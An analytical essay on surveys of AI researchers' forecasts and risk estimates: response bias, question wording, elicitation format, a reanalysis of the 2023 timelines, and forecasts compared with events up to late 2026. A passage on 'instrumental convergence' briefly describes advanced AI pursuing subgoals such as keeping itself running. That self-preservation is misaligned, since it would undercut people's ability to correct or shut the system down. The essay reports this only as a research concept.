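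None of this directly measures the opinions of people who didn't respond. If exactly half of the invited researchers would have given at least 5%, response rates of 17.4% in that half and 12.6% in the other would still have produced the survey's 58%. That gap is similar to the one for highly cited authors, so a modest bias could have pushed the median up to 5% from something a little lower. But if only one researcher in ten would have given at least 5%, the worried ones would have had to respond at about 12 times the rate of the rest, which is hard to believe given the vague invitation and $50 payment.

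Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, while people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median by flooding the survey.

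But it does not rule out bias among people who had thought little about AI. Someone in that group who is uneasy about AI may be more willing to spend 16 minutes on a survey than a colleague who finds the subject silly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of 89 people at an event at Harvard, found no significant link between how familiar people were with the subject and how high they rated the risk beforehand. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they do not represent machine learning researchers, but the result shows why removing the people who know the subject well may not remove the worried ones.

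The Harvard study also found that the less familiar people were with the subject, the more a single event changed their estimates. This is a problem for Grace's reply, because the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern are also the most likely to have made up a number on the spot.

### Who paid and who chose the questions

Scientific American also reported concerns about AI Impacts' funding. The organization had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI objected to the movement setting the agenda.

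Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to the respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to bias the results. A better safeguard is that the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so others can check the work.

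Dietterich's complaint was closer to saying that the questions reflected the team's own interests, which can happen even when a team is honest. He objected that some questions told people to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run outcomes did require that assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and their means were higher. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. The survey did ask 1,345 people about 11 other scenarios, and false information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Mitchell's remaining criticism was that the team had left out the main conferences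 on AI ethics, so the results represent the views of people who publish at technical venues.

### What 5% means

Even if everyone had answered, Grace's own warning from 2016 would still apply: people who write 5% may mean something far smaller.

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that college graduates gave a median 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they showed people examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

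The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which one mattered. Format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone who wants to express a small risk might choose a higher number when writing a percentage. But that can hardly explain a factor of 600,000. The examples probably explain much of the difference because they showed people what very small chances look like, though they may also have pushed the answers too low.

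Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant those answers seriously while the 5% answers were not serious. She says she knows of only one experiment with this result. She also notes that people who had thought more about AI's impacts, and had presumably seen more examples of rare events, gave slightly higher numbers.

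These are good arguments against the idea that people rounded up a tiny number, but they are weaker if respondents had no number in mind. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argued that researchers will give a figure when a survey asks for one, but that it does not represent a probability they hold. Someone like that may pick a low point on a scale from 0 to 100, and would pick a very different one on a scale that runs to one in many millions. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, so the effect on them may be much smaller. Giving a random half of them the odds version would test this directly.

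Karger does not claim that the lower numbers are correct. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the estimates could be too high or too low. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws a stronger conclusion in its title. Grace agrees that the numbers are only rough estimates, but argues that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not they write them down. The survey also shows that the people who build AI are not all confident that it is safe, whether or not the 5% figure is accurate.

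Grace concedes most on the wording of the question. Techdirt had called "disempowerment of the human species" vague and complained that the question had no time limit. The 2023 survey added a version limited to 100 years but kept the phrase. Grace wanted the phrase to include futures in which some humans survive but humanity has effectively lost its place, and she accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she suspects extinction is only a small part of what they had in mind.

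Little of this reached the headlines in January 2024. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) at least referred to an "extinction-level event" in the text. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The question about losing control had a median answer of 10% and covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

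## Since 2024: a new analysis, forecasts checked against events, and newer surveys

The 2023 survey's date of 2047 depends on how Grace's team turned each person's three answers into a curve and then combined the curves. On 16 December 2024, AI Impacts announced a new analysis of the same data. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) rewrote the code from scratch and tried other ways of doing both steps.

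### Reanalysing the 2023 answers

Two numbers fix a gamma curve, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but usually not the third as well. Adamczewski found that least squares, the fitting method Grace and colleagues had used, often sacrificed one of the outer points. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The curve's odds were 777 times the respondent's. This can happen because least squares treats a gap of a few percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale. Adamczewski recommended the log loss instead:

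L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. If p is 90%, the penalty grows without limit as q approaches 100%, so the best-fitting curve can't have q too close to 100% at that point.

Adamczewski also built curves that pass through all three points. Neither change moved the aggregate forecast much. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but most were acceptable. Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the errors have so little effect on the aggregate.

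How the curves are combined matters more. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the plain average, which Grace's team used, is 5.5%. If the first person lowers their estimate to 0.1%, a tenth of the original, the average falls only to 5.05%.

An alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 10% chance means 1 to 9. Multiplying them gives 1 to 891, whose square root is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% gives a product of 1 to 8,991 and a square root of about 1 to 95, or 1.0%.

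The second method does not discount the answers of very confident people, which is a flaw if they are overconfident. It also fails on the ESPAI data, because many respondents entered 0% or 100%, and one such answer can make the whole result 0% or 100%. Averaging years is no better, since the mean answer in 2023 for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski chose the median, which gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

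The other big change was to pool the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), weighting them equally. Adamczewski argued that the two questions are about practically the same thing, and that people will remember a single date whatever the authors do.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

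The 2110 in the middle column comes from Adamczewski's table, while the text of the reanalysis repeats the published 2116.

Pooling explains most of the 26-year move in the 50% date, since the mean and the median give very similar 50% dates when each question is analyzed separately. Using the median instead of the mean mainly narrows the spread. The 20% date moves later and the 80% date moves earlier, because the minorities who expect automation soon or think it very distant no longer pull the curve up or down.

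Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence in pooling but "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, so 2073 should not be treated as a correction of 2047. One objection is that a date pooled from two conflicting sets of answers is nobody's opinion. Adamczewski replies that Grace's team already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which conflict too. That is a good reply on consistency, but nothing in the data suggests that the true date lies between the answers to the two questions. The analysis does show that a defensible change in method can move the headline date by twice as much as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

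Adamczewski is most confident about a simpler change, which is to show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the original charts shows how precisely the team had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion.

Readers who see a date from the 2023 results usually see only the earlier of the two, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski went through 20 articles that cited the results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven is a small sample, but a more recent review of the field follows the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the change in expert opinion through the HLMI dates of 2061 and 2047.

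### Forecasts checked against events

The milestone forecasts from the 2016 survey were the first that could be checked against events. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the release of ChatGPT, compared the median dates for the 32 milestones with what AI could do by then and concluded that respondents had got the overall pace "just right". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a Brier score for the same survey. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

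The experts scored 0.19 at first and 0.21 after the scorer reconsidered two milestones. That is only a little better than answering 50% every time, so many of the individual forecasts can't have been very good, and "just right" must mean that the early and late errors roughly balanced. Some of the 2022 forecasts seem to have become outdated sooner. Respondents expected several tasks to be about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them a few months later.

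By late 2026 the forecasting errors no longer balanced out, at least in mathematics. The table compares four milestones from the 2023 survey with events up to December 2026.

| Milestone | Forecast for a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously build a payment processing site from scratch | by 2028 | Very probably feasible by 2026 |
| Autonomously download and fine-tune a large language model | by 2028 | Very probably feasible by 2026 |
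| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Navier–Stokes apparently solved in September 2026, the Riemann hypothesis proved in November |

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gave the two mathematical dates as 22 and 27 years away. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), though formal validation could take several years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November 2026. The 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late.

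The evidence on publishable theorems is nearly as strong. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, and Todd counts hundreds of important open problems that AI had solved by that month. That is enough to call proving publishable theorems routine. But the milestone also required machines to come up with the theorems themselves, and somebody had already posed these problems. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could do this kind of mathematics.

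Another mathematical milestone was matching the best students in the Putnam competition, whose problems are very hard but have known solutions. In 2016, respondents predicted this for 2050. According to Todd, by September 2026 AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems that also have known answers. FrontierMath is a different test, but a score this high makes the 2050 forecast look decades too late.

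The evidence for the two software milestones is less direct. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Todd reports that this length reached three hours in April 2026. A developer can fine-tune a model with existing tools in that time, but would probably need longer to build a complete payment site.

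Both tasks also counted as feasible if a top lab could do them within a year, whether or not anybody had tried. A public success therefore gives the latest date at which a task can have become feasible, and the true date may be earlier, by a year or even more. For the same reason, the lack of a public success does not prove a forecast wrong. The software forecasts look a little late at worst, and an event that arrives two years before its 50% date is not very surprising.

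The mathematical forecasts were no better in the next survey. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median date for AI solving a problem like a Millennium problem was about 2054. It happened less than two years after the survey, so the median was almost three decades too late. The shift from 2050 to 2054 may reflect a change in method rather than opinion, because AI Impacts had planned to analyse later surveys with Adamczewski's code.

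These errors suggest that 2047 is too late for HLMI, but less strongly than they first appear to. In 2016, respondents put research mathematics only about two years before HLMI. If they were right, HLMI should be very close. They more likely had the order wrong, and a machine can do research mathematics while still failing at many other tasks. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and their absence would be odd if machines were about to do everything.

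The misses also aren't independent. A respondent who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics would have been wrong about the Putnam, publishable theorems and the Millennium problems, so these misses are closer to one large error than to three. These milestones are also among AI's most famous successes, and a fair test would cover the whole list, including tasks that machines still can't do. Zhang and colleagues found no link between predicting early dates for milestones and predicting early dates for human-level AI, which is another reason for caution.

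Events in mathematics are even weaker evidence about the risk answers. The question about long-run outcomes had respondents assume that HLMI would exist, so they were not judging when it would arrive. The date could still matter indirectly. Someone who gave a 5% chance of disaster while expecting decades of safety research beforehand might give a higher number if HLMI arrived much sooner.

### The 2024 survey and a larger one from London

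In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". It had published them by October 2026, nearly two years after respondents answered. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

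A team at University College London, led by Cian O'Donovan, had already run a larger survey in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 4,260 researchers took part, 71% of them with PhDs. Of all respondents, 54% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. At that rate, small differences in who answers can change the result a lot. If 5% of those who saw more benefits had replied but only 3% of everyone else had, a true share of 41% would have appeared as 54%. The team also collected the responses before the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the results reflect opinion before much of AI's progress in mathematics.

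The London team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". That is a stronger conclusion than the question supports, because a person can put a 5% chance on human extinction and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. Many ESPAI respondents did something like this in 2023, when false information was their most common concern. Answers to an open question show what people think of first, so the London result is good evidence that for most researchers this isn't extinction, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

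Familiarity with the subject may explain some of the differences between researchers. In another 2025 survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

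One explanation is that people become more worried when they learn the arguments. Another is that worried people seek the arguments out, while people who find the subject silly stop reading before they encounter the term. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem applies to the 2023 ESPAI, where people who had thought more about the subject also gave higher estimates of the risk.

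### A panel that answers repeatedly

Each ESPAI drew a new group of respondents, so results can change because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger works, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly and track how their views change. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had been able to track changes in individual views on HLMI for only 49 people.

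The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. This is much earlier than the ESPAI's forecast of 2054, partly because the LEAP question also counts help. About half the variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The vast majority of the forecasts implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting when they said superintelligence was imminent.

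LEAP also asks about things that people can check within a year or two, and many of those forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel also expected METR's 80% measure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. Todd found that the experts did better than superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events. The superforecasters' practice at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI, which gives some support for surveying researchers.

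LEAP's best-known result needed a correction. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing Pulitzer-worthy novels, developing new cures for cancer and outcompeting any human software engineer. The reported chance of a slow scenario, in which AI remained a useful assistant, was 28%. A commenter objected that the panel had never given these probabilities. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

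The share of panellists expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability that the rapid scenario will happen. One expert might answer 23% because they expect AI in 2030 to fall between the scenarios, with 23 panellists in 100 calling it closest to "rapid". That expert could still give almost no chance to the novels and cures in the description. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everything in the description will happen, in which case the whole panel will choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. We therefore can't infer from the average how likely the panel thought rapid progress was. The Institute accepted the point within weeks and reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

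### Calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026 some researchers were publicly giving much higher estimates of the risk than the median in any of these surveys. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People who volunteer a number in public are far less typical of the field than people who answer a survey with a vague invitation, and these three were estimating different things.

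A survey reported on 7 November 2026 suggests that concern had spread further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred a slower pace. Opinion may well have shifted after three years of fast progress, but the two figures don't show by how much, because the questions differed. The ESPAI asked which pace of AI progress as a whole would make people most optimistic. A researcher could want the few largest developers to stop and still hope for faster progress in the rest of the field.
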